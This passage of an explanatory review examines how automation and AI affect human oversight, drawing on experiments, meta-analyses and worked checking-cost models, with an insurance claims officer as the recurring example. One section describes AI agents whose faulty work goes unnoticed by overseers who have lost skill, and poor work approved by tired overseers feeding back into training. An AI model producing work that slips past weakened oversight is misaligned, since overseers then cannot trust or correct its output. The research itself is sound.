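The benefit during normal operation is fairly secure, but the evidence of harm is weaker than the table may suggest. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. These tests are legitimate when researchers have a prediction, but two-tailed tests would roughly double the values, to .06 for manual performance and .10 for situation awareness, both above the usual .05 threshold. The workload result is weaker still, because the reported test statistic of −1.284 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11 rather than .056.

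Results also differ between individual experiments. Of the nine that measured a return to manual work, five had a negative tau, three had a tau at or near zero, and one had a positive tau of .333. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that awareness rose with automation.

Tau also doesn't measure how much worse people performed. The researchers counted every statistically non-significant difference as a tie, so an experiment with two conditions could score only +1, 0 or −1. A small but statistically significant loss would count as much as a large one, and a large loss in a tiny experiment could count as a tie. They acknowledge that this coarse coding may have hidden real effects. Their measure of situation awareness was broad, including both direct tests of what people knew and errors, such as following wrong advice, that they took as signs of poor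 awareness.

The most practical finding comes from six experiments that compared automation that only gathered and analysed information with automation that also helped select an action. In these experiments, the average tau was .68 for normal performance and −.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves, and become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine takes over that choice. For the insurer, the dangerous step would be moving from an AI that estimates the cost of a repair to one that recommends what to pay.

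The figure of −.90 is large, but only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and the same three researchers conducted both. The boundary was also looked for only after the overall results were known. The explanation is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's finding about passive processing, but so few experiments can't establish a general threshold.

### The dispute over professional crews

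Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that two of those four gave military personnel tasks at least partly outside their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured a return to manual work, and it found no significant effect. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about how people with years of training respond to a failure.

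*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a full control room. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. During a test of the plant's pressure relief system, a valve stuck open. The crew had to recognise the problem and close another valve to isolate the stuck one, first during the test and then again as further faults developed.

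Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested how people handle a failed valve while the procedure system, whose degree of automation the researchers had varied, kept working. A proper test would have made the procedure system disappear, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition. It is not obvious why more help from a working assistant should make people worse at dealing with a broken valve, and it might well make them better.

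The same distinction applies to insurance claims. An officer investigating a garage's forged invoice may benefit from all the help the AI can give, but if the AI has misjudged the invoice and recommends payment, its help is the problem. Anyone who has to answer for an AI's decisions mainly needs to know about the second case.

The reply made four further objections:

- **Awareness.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Knowing that a valve is important differs from knowing whether it is open.
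- **Operators' own reports.** The crews' ratings of their out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- **Sample size.** Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- **Normal operation.** The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test the whole trade-off.

The argument resumed in 2024 with a set of commentaries on a later article by the same two researchers. Although Endsley defended the lumberjack effect, she rejected Wickens's main objection and considered the stuck valve representative of many automation failures. The two researchers' description of the scenario partly supports her, because the open valve prevented the procedure system from continuing. The system had met a situation it couldn't handle, much as the autopilot had on Air France 447, though it hadn't broken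 down. Unlike an AI that confidently gives the wrong answer, it stopped visibly.

Endsley agreed with the other objections and added some of her own. She argued that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect another, and that ratings at the end of a scenario could reflect what operators had worked out by then instead of what they knew when the fault occurred. She also argued that automation can raise awareness by freeing people's attention, but that this benefit tends to disappear when other tasks compete for that attention. As evidence from outside the laboratory, she listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and attributed 58 percent of them to loss of awareness or being out of the loop. The list shows that the problem affects professionals, but not how often it occurs or whether less automation would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

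The two researchers answered that crews hadn't just learned the solution, since some found it late and some never did. Operators had also faced several problems at once as faults accumulated. In response to the concern about sample size, they cited a reanalysis with data from two more scenarios and a statistical power of .94, which still found no effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They thought the crews' reports of being out of the loop might reflect unfamiliar technology or a negative attitude to automation.

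The reanalysis largely resolves the objection about sample size, but not the one about what failed. The procedure system never misled these crews, so more data from them won't show what happens to crews when it does.

The two sides also interpret the lumberjack effect differently. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general prediction, so a realistic experiment that doesn't find the effect would count against it. Endsley treats it as a change in probabilities that depends on the task, the display, training and competing work. Her version is easier to defend and probably closer to the truth, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to know whether a particular system will cause trouble.

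A better experiment would use licensed crews, measure their performance in normal operation, test their awareness before anything went wrong, and then have the support system itself give bad advice. The nuclear researchers say they have begun simulator studies of subtler automation failures. So far, there is reasonable evidence that delegation weakens students' ability to take over simple tasks, particularly when the machine selects the action, but it is still unclear whether long training protects professionals.

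### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The experiments above last hours or days, so they can't show skills fading over months. There is more direct evidence from medicine, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured how clinicians performed without AI after becoming used to it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas can develop into cancer, and doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

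The clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to perform some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

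| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference. The rate fell at all four clinics, although four doctors improved.

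The last row complicates a simple deskilling explanation, because detection with the AI on was also lower than before the clinics had any AI. If the only change was that doctors lost some unaided skill, a useful detection tool should have made up for at least part of the loss, and it may have done so. But a change in patients or working conditions would also have lowered both rates. Across all examinations after the software arrived, detection was about 24 percent, so the clinics were finding adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before.

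Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. A change in the mix of patients might also explain it, since the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

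The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors, who account for about two thirds of the missing detections. The drop among the 14 men, from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, could easily be chance. Detection also fell most at the clinics with the highest initial rates, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

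Even if the AI did cause the fall, "skill loss" may be the wrong description. The doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience and kept practising without the software in nearly half their examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without the AI. That would be a change of habit, such as waiting for the software to point something out, and a doctor could presumably reverse it faster than she could relearn a lost skill.

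Doctors may instead have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call skill reallocation in a letter with the same title as the study. A doctor who expects the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The colonoscopy researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that properly designed trials must establish whether the effect is real. Prospective work has begun, including *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial with doctors of different levels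 of experience.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Bainbridge's worry about the next generation has some support from surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years observing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees gradually take on more of the operation. A surgeon at a robot's console can do most of the work alone, so the trainee mainly watches.

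Only a minority of the surgical trainees Beane studied became competent in robotic surgery, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic work early and got less general training as a result, rehearsed with simulators and recorded operations, and took on difficult work with less supervision than hospital policy required.

The surgeon controls the robot's movements in this study, so the robot has almost no autonomy. Trainees lost practice because the robot made the surgeon less dependent on their help. An AI can have the same effect if it does the routine work that beginners used to do. At the insurer, an experienced officer with a good AI might no longer need a junior colleague to assess simple claims. Her own skill could remain excellent for years while nobody learned to replace her. Beane's observations don't show how common this is in other occupations, but they describe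 a loss that a test of experienced staff would miss.

### When the overseer supervises agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Companies assign people to supervise agents, but using those agents over a long period weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

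Delegation weakens a user's ability to take over both during a task and over a longer period. While an agent works, it produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than the user can follow, and she has to judge its requests for approval while pursuing her own goal. She soon loses track of what the agent is doing. Over a longer period, she has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and solve problems herself. People who start using an agent while they are still learning a job may never learn enough to notice its mistakes.

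Software developers provide the closest examples. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also became distant from code that they were supposed to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. (They may also simply check less, which is a separate problem from being unable to check.)

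The paper adds a danger that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, because their control systems didn't learn bad behavior from worn-out operators. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, so if tired or unskilled overseers approve poor work, their approval can become part of the training and encourage more of it.

Much of the evidence in the paper comes from related cases, such as chat assistants, essay writing and developers' accounts of their own work. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but measuring the same overseers' skills before and after months of supervising agents would test it much better. It is also unclear whether supervision itself causes the loss of skill. In Bainbridge's account, people lose the skills they stop using. A developer who reads an agent's code closely every day may write code less fluently after a year but become better at finding faults. If she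 approves most of it unread, she practises neither skill. Mitchell and her co-authors want companies to guard against skill loss with deliberate pauses in the agent's work, job rotation and procedures that keep people's own skills in use.

How far the older research applies to generative AI is uncertain. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that the lumberjack effect and similar findings come only from studies of trained operators in bounded domains. Generative AI produces finished work on almost any subject for people with no training in its use, and it automates all four stages at once, from gathering information to carrying out the result. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the old effects persist, strengthen or change form under these conditions.

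They describe the participants as trained operators, which seems at odds with Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that most were students. Both are right in a sense, because the students were trained, but only for the experimental task and often for just a few hours. The classic results therefore come from people with less training than a licensed nuclear crew but more than a member of the public using a chatbot, and researchers have to extrapolate to both groups.

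The idea of taking over doesn't quite fit many users of generative AI, because they never had the skill they delegate. The claims officer once knew how to assess a damaged car and could learn to do it again. But someone who asks an AI to draft a contract without ever having learned any law can't draft it herself if the AI fails. An experiment that compared her skill before and after she used the AI would find no loss.

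## Why people check a more accurate AI less

A claims officer who has kept all her skill can still let a bad payment through because she didn't check it. As the AI improves, she may check less for two reasons. Her attention may drift because the AI is nearly always right, even if she means to keep checking. Or she may choose to check less because each check takes as much effort as before but finds fewer mistakes. The difference matters to her employer because higher stakes should make her choose to check more, but may do little to stop her attention from drifting.

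### Attention drifts from a source that is rarely wrong

Human factors researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine less closely than the task requires because the machine usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) combined research on complacency and automation bias, which others had mostly studied separately, and explained both through attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

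An officer whose only task is to check the AI's recommendations might therefore check them well. If she also answers the phone and writes to garages, she has to give something less attention, and the recommendations have needed her attention least.

Automation bias usually covers both following an AI's wrong advice and missing a problem that the AI didn't flag. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues used the term only for following wrong advice, and linked missing an unflagged problem to complacency. They studied the automation's first failure, after people had seen only a run of correct operation.

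Officers will often find no errors in a long run of claims, even when the AI is mediocre. Suppose an officer checks every claim and catches 7 errors out of 10. If the AI is right 80% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that she finds no errors in her first 20 claims. If it is right 90% of the time, the chance is about 23%. An officer who then stops checking also stops finding errors, so she has no reason to revise her impression of the AI, even if it gets worse.

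### When a check is worth its cost

The second explanation does not depend on lapses of attention. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let *d* be the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, *L* the checker's own loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the time and effort a check takes her.

If she doesn't check, she loses (1 − *p*)·*L* per claim on average. If she does, she pays *c* every time and still misses some errors, so her average cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *d*)·*L*. Checking is the cheaper option when

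(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*.

The left side is what a check saves her on average. It shrinks towards zero as the AI improves, while *c* stays the same. So for any fixed stakes, a self-interested checker stops checking once the AI's accuracy passes a certain level.

The following numbers are invented. The officer catches 70% of errors when she checks (*d* = 0.7). An error lowers her payoff by 100, and a check lowers it by 10.

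| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from a check | 14 | 7 |
| Cost of a check | 10 | 10 |
| What the officer does | Checks | Stops checking |
| Claims that end in error | 6% | 10% |

The new AI makes half as many errors, yet more wrong payments go out. The officer stops checking when the AI's accuracy reaches about 85.7%, and the share of claims that end in error then jumps from 4.3% to 14.3%. Without her checks, the AI would have to be 94% accurate to match the error rate of the 80% accurate AI with them. Real people wouldn't all stop checking at the same point, so across a whole office the error rate would rise gradually and then fall.

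The rule also links checking to the loss of skill. With the 80% AI, checking is worthwhile for the officer only if she catches more than half of the errors. If she is out of practice, she is less likely to catch them, so she has less reason to check.

The *p* in the rule is the chance that this particular recommendation is right, so she can do better if she knows which claims the AI is more likely to get wrong. Suppose the 90% AI is right on 98% of simple claims and 82% of complicated ones, with equal numbers of each. If she knew only the average, she would check nothing, but if she knew both rates, she would check only the complicated claims. Then 3.7% of all claims would end in error, fewer than in either column of the table.

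### When skipping the check does harm

Errors can rise even when the officer is making the right choice. If the whole loss from an error is 100, leaving the 90% AI unchecked costs 10 per claim. Checking it would cost 13: 10 for the check and 3 for the errors she would still miss. The old arrangement cost 16. The new AI saves more on checking than it adds in losses from errors, so an insurer that forced her to check would be wasting her time.

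This changes when other people bear part of the loss. The officer might lose 100 through a reprimand or a smaller bonus, while an honest customer whose claim she wrongly refuses loses much more. In every row below, she considers only her own loss of 100, so she behaves the same way each time.

| Total loss from an error | 80% AI, checked | 90% AI, unchecked | 90% AI, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 10 | 13 |
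| 200 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| 300 | 28 | 30 | 19 |

At a total loss of 200, the upgrade still helps, but less than it would if she kept checking. At 300, the people affected are worse off than they were with the old AI, even though the insurer's new one is better. She ought to check the new AI once the total loss exceeds about 143, and the upgrade does harm once the loss exceeds 250.

The insurer could raise *L*, for example by making her answerable for errors, but the *L* needed to get her to check rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. She would check a 90% accurate AI only if she lost more than 143 per error, and a 99% accurate one only if she lost more than 1,429.

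The calculation so far assumes that she never overturns a correct recommendation. If she overturns a share *f* of them, and each of these mistakes causes the same loss as a missed error, a check saves only ((1 − *p*)·*d* − *p*·*f*)·*L*. With the 90% AI, overturning about 8 in 100 correct recommendations would cancel the benefit of checking, even if checking took no effort. With the 80% AI, it would take about 17 in 100. A more accurate AI therefore requires a better checker, and an organisation that only tells people to be more sceptical may get worse decisions.

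### The recruiters who fell asleep at the wheel

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the best-known test of whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform and had each review 44 applications for a software engineering job. They judged only whether each applicant's mathematical ability was good enough for an interview.

He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had measured mathematical ability, so he knew which decisions were correct. Most hiring studies can't score decisions this way.

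He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI tools. One tool was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third reported the true answer. The instructions stated how accurate the recruiter's tool was. Recruiters judged the first 4 applications alone and the next 8 with the tool, and learned after each of these decisions whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, each extra correct decision was worth about 60 cents.

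The figures below exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The rows with AI add Dell’Acqua's estimated effects to the average for unaided recruiters.

| AI tool | Correct decisions | Score on a 10-point scale | Seconds per application | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
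| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect tools relied on it too much and judged applicants less accurately as a result. The evidence on time supports part of this. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the 85% group spent about as long as recruiters without AI, and the 1.4-second gap between them could easily be chance. The weaker tool seems to have increased the time recruiters spent more than the stronger tool reduced it. His other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, hardly differed between the groups.

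The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The 75% and 85% groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.52). The claim rests on the 10-point scale, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, from 1 for a confident wrong decision to 10 for a confident correct one. The 75% group did better on this scale (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). These recruiters may have made slightly better decisions, or may only have had a better sense of when they were right.

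Two of the paper's other claims have little support in its figures. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved, but their advantage over unaided recruiters was practically the same in the first and second halves of the scored applications. He also attributes the weaker tool's benefit to experienced recruiters. The tool raised their scores by 0.29 points and those of less experienced recruiters by 0.12, but the groups were so small that this difference could well be chance.

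The economist Jason Collins raises a different objection in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The recruiters with the 85% tool got about 74% of decisions right, but would have got 85% right if they had always followed it. On his reading, they followed it too little. The recruiters with the perfect tool show this more clearly. They had been told that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they wrongly rejected about 15 of every 100 recommendations.

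Collins also noticed that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the 85% tool read that it performed "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% tool read that it performed "well" and had made "some". The wording might have affected them more than the numbers did. He doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. I think the experiment gives fairly good evidence that people work harder when they believe their AI is weaker, but poor evidence that a weaker AI leads to better decisions.

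Dell'Acqua's theoretical model shows how a weaker AI could lead to better decisions. The AI gives the recruiter a probability that an applicant is good enough. She can act on it or investigate, which reveals the truth at a cost *C*. Because a correct decision is worth 1 to her, she investigates whenever the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, she investigates an applicant whom the AI rates at 60% but accepts a rating of 95% without investigating. This is the checking rule with *d* and *L* both set to 1, applied to one applicant at a time.

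In the model, she gets every decision right when the AI is useless, because she investigates everyone. She also gets every decision right when the AI is perfect, with no effort. Between these extremes, she trusts some ratings that turn out to be wrong, so the accuracy of her decisions first falls and then rises as the AI improves. The model also implies that people who underestimate an AI make better decisions, because they investigate more.

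Both results depend on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification and expects that accuracy would still dip without that assumption. But the unaided recruiters got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong, and those with the perfect tool lost accuracy every time they trusted their own judgement over the tool's.

### Choosing a less reliable AI

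An organisation that wants people to keep making an effort could deliberately use a less reliable AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses an economic model to examine when this makes sense. In the model, an organisation lets either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices match the organisation's aims more closely, but the person can learn which option is better if she makes an effort, and the organisation has to give her a reason to do so.

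Suppose the officer gives up 10 to investigate a claim and gains 60 if her findings decide the outcome. If the AI settles 90% of claims regardless of what she finds, she gains only 6 on average from investigating, less than the 10 she gives up, so she doesn't do it. If the AI can settle only 70%, she gains 18 on average and investigates. The insurer then gets fewer good decisions from the AI, but its officer knows the files.

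In the model, an organisation that wants this effort is more likely to leave the decision to the person and to invest less in the AI's reliability. It may even adopt a biased AI. For example, an officer who knows that the AI leans towards refusing claims has a reason to collect evidence for customers she believes. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

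The model shows that a less reliable AI can be the better choice, but not how often it is. In the claims example with a total loss of 300, going back from the unchecked 90% AI to the checked 80% one would save 2 per claim, while getting the officer to check the 90% AI would save 11. Using a worse AI to keep the officer attentive therefore makes sense only if the insurer can't do so by other means. The recruiter results don't support using a worse AI either, because people working with the 75% tool made more mistakes than the 85% tool would have made alone. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives, more engaging tasks and AI designed to keep people involved.

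### Drivers who look away from the road

A driver has far more to lose than a recruiter with a $20 bonus. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with partial automation. At this level of automation, level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

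Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by an average of about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured studies with positive results, and no significant difference between real roads and simulators.

The results for side tasks, such as texting or using the radio, are less clear. Drivers did somewhat more side tasks with automation (0.28), but most of the increase came from three groups of drivers in simulators. On real roads, the increase was 0.11 and could be due to chance. The side-task studies also showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

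Drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without automation. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers get bored when the car steers, and look for other things to do until the demands on them return to a comfortable level. That would explain both why their eyes wandered and why their workload didn't change. Another possible explanation for both is that watching an automated system is hard work.

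Boredom explains drifting attention better than a calculated choice does. A driver who misses a hazard may die, and she gives up very little by keeping her eyes on the road. The checking rule can still explain a single two-second glance at the dashboard, because the automation is very unlikely to fail in that time. But if she applied the same reasoning to one glance after another, she could look away for much of the journey, and few drivers would defend doing that.

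These studies compare automation with no automation, so they don't show whether drivers look away from the road more when the car drives better. Some of the extra glances away may also be harmless, since a driver who isn't steering doesn't have to keep adjusting her position in the lane.

Studies of experience with automation are more relevant, because experienced users have had time to see it succeed. In an on-road study by Naujoks and colleagues, which Vasta and Biondi include, drivers didn't do more side tasks overall when using automation, but those who had used such systems before did. In Miller and Boyle's simulator study, drivers' glances away from the road grew longer towards the end of an automated drive, but not of a manual one. Complacency would produce both patterns. However, fatigue could also explain the second, and the first may arise because people who choose to buy such cars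 already differ from other drivers.

### Checking an AI agent

The HBS AI Institute at Harvard has since revisited the recruiter experiment with AI agents in mind, asking whether a "perfect" partner slowly erodes the attention that oversight requires. Agents change every term in the checking rule. The recruiters knew their tool's accuracy and could compare each recommendation with a short application, but a person who asks an agent to investigate a claim and write a report seldom knows how likely the agent is to be right. She has to estimate *p* from experience, and a run of good reports may mislead her.

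A long report also takes longer to check. If a check cost the officer 30 instead of 10, she would check an AI only if its accuracy were below about 57%, so she would no longer check even the 80% AI. She may also catch fewer errors, because a mistake in an early step can be hard to spot in a polished conclusion. People may therefore check an agent less than a simple recommendation tool even if the agent is no more accurate.

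Users could spend less effort on checking by reviewing only the steps where they expect trouble, as experienced Claude Code users may have been doing. That works only if they can recognise the risky steps, which is harder when the agent's errors look just like its successes.

Researchers could test whether people check a more accurate agent less by choice or because their attention drifts. They could vary the agent's accuracy and the user's stakes in the same experiment, and plant errors for users to find. If people with a lot to lose kept checking an accurate agent while others stopped, that would suggest people choose how much to check. If both groups tried to check but missed the planted errors equally often, raising the stakes further would probably help little.

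## How much influence people keep when the AI is the better judge

A claims officer who is in good practice and checks every file may still be a worse judge of claims than the insurer's AI. The insurer would then want to know whether her involvement makes payments more accurate than the AI's recommendations alone. More than a hundred experiments bear on this question. The officer, who is accountable for the payments, might also ask how much they depend on her, which is harder to determine because it first requires a measure of influence.

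### When a pair does worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured performance on a task by people alone, by the AI alone, and by people working with the AI.

They used Hedges' *g* to put different tasks on one scale. It divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

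| Performance of people with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did better alone, when that was the people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever did better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better at their tasks with AI than without it, but on average the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came from cases where the AI was stronger than the person. Even in those cases, people did much better with the AI than alone (*g* = 0.74). An officer with a superior AI would therefore make better decisions than she did alone, but worse ones than the AI would make without her.

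The last row also shows that people kept some influence. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Anyone who always copied that output would have done exactly as well as the AI, so people working with a stronger AI must have changed its answers often enough to make the results noticeably worse.

The accuracy of a person and an AI working together is the AI's accuracy, plus the share of answers the person corrects, minus the share she changes from right to wrong. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so in every 100 reviews they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone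 and 90% with the AI, so in every 100 photographs they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. An example shows why this second skill matters. Suppose the officer is right about 80% of claims and the AI about 90%, every claim needs a yes or a no, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 claims in 100, and the AI will be right about 18 of those. Out of the 100 claims, the officer gets 80 right if she always keeps her own answer, 90 if she always accepts the AI's, and 85 if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

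She can beat the AI only if she recognises the 8 claims where she is right and insists mainly on those. People tend to check an accurate AI less, which makes such claims harder to recognise.

In this meta-analysis, neither the AI's explanations nor statements of its confidence made a significant difference, though one might expect either to help people judge when to disagree with the AI.

The split by relative ability compares experiments that had different tasks and participants, so it doesn't prove that ability caused the gains and losses. Results also differed by type of task. About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, and these showed a loss (−0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically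 significant.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and her co-authors note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very costly mistakes. If the officer wrongly overturns ten recommendations at a cost of £200 each but stops one £20,000 fraud, she makes the decisions less accurate but saves the insurer a net £18,000.

### The same comparison with generative AI

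Most of the systems in those experiments were predictive models that sorted cases into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

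In both analyses, the average human-AI pair performed worse than its better member. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that generative AI has made collaboration worse, because the confidence intervals overlap, the tasks differ, and the later figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the new result rests on much less evidence than the size of the review suggests. The other experiments can show that people improved with the AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and her co-authors also included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the models were probably older than those now in use.

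AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on a model from another developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions. The researchers consider their checks too small to establish how reliable the process is.

In both analyses, dividing the work appears as a possible remedy. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the later analysis, pairs that divided the work did better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the person or AI working alone. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger improvements over people alone, unlike in 2024. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests,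 and they present these results as ideas for experiments.

### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

We can't tell from a pair's poor performance alone whether the person trusted the AI too much or too little. One way to find out is to record what an expert believes before and after she sees the AI's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz did this with professional radiologists in an experiment reported in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), using an AI that gave its predictions as probabilities.

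*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports that in another study, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. Both studies found "automation neglect", meaning that people give the AI's information too little weight compared with their own.

Suppose half of all patients have a certain disease. After looking at one patient's X-ray, a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient has it, and the AI gives a probability of 90%. If their evidence is independent, she should combine the two by multiplying the odds. Odds of 3 to 7 and 9 to 1 make 27 to 7, a probability of about 79%. If she instead gives the AI's evidence half weight by halving its log odds, which turns 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, she arrives at only about 56%. She might then order another test for a patient who needed treatment.

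The right weight for the AI's prediction also depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the radiologist's. If both relied on the same shadow on the X-ray, multiplying the odds counts the shadow twice. She may therefore have good reason to give the AI less weight than its accuracy alone would justify, but to tell whether the evidence overlaps, she would need to know what the AI based its prediction on.

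Experiments like this one are short, and people's habits change as they get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

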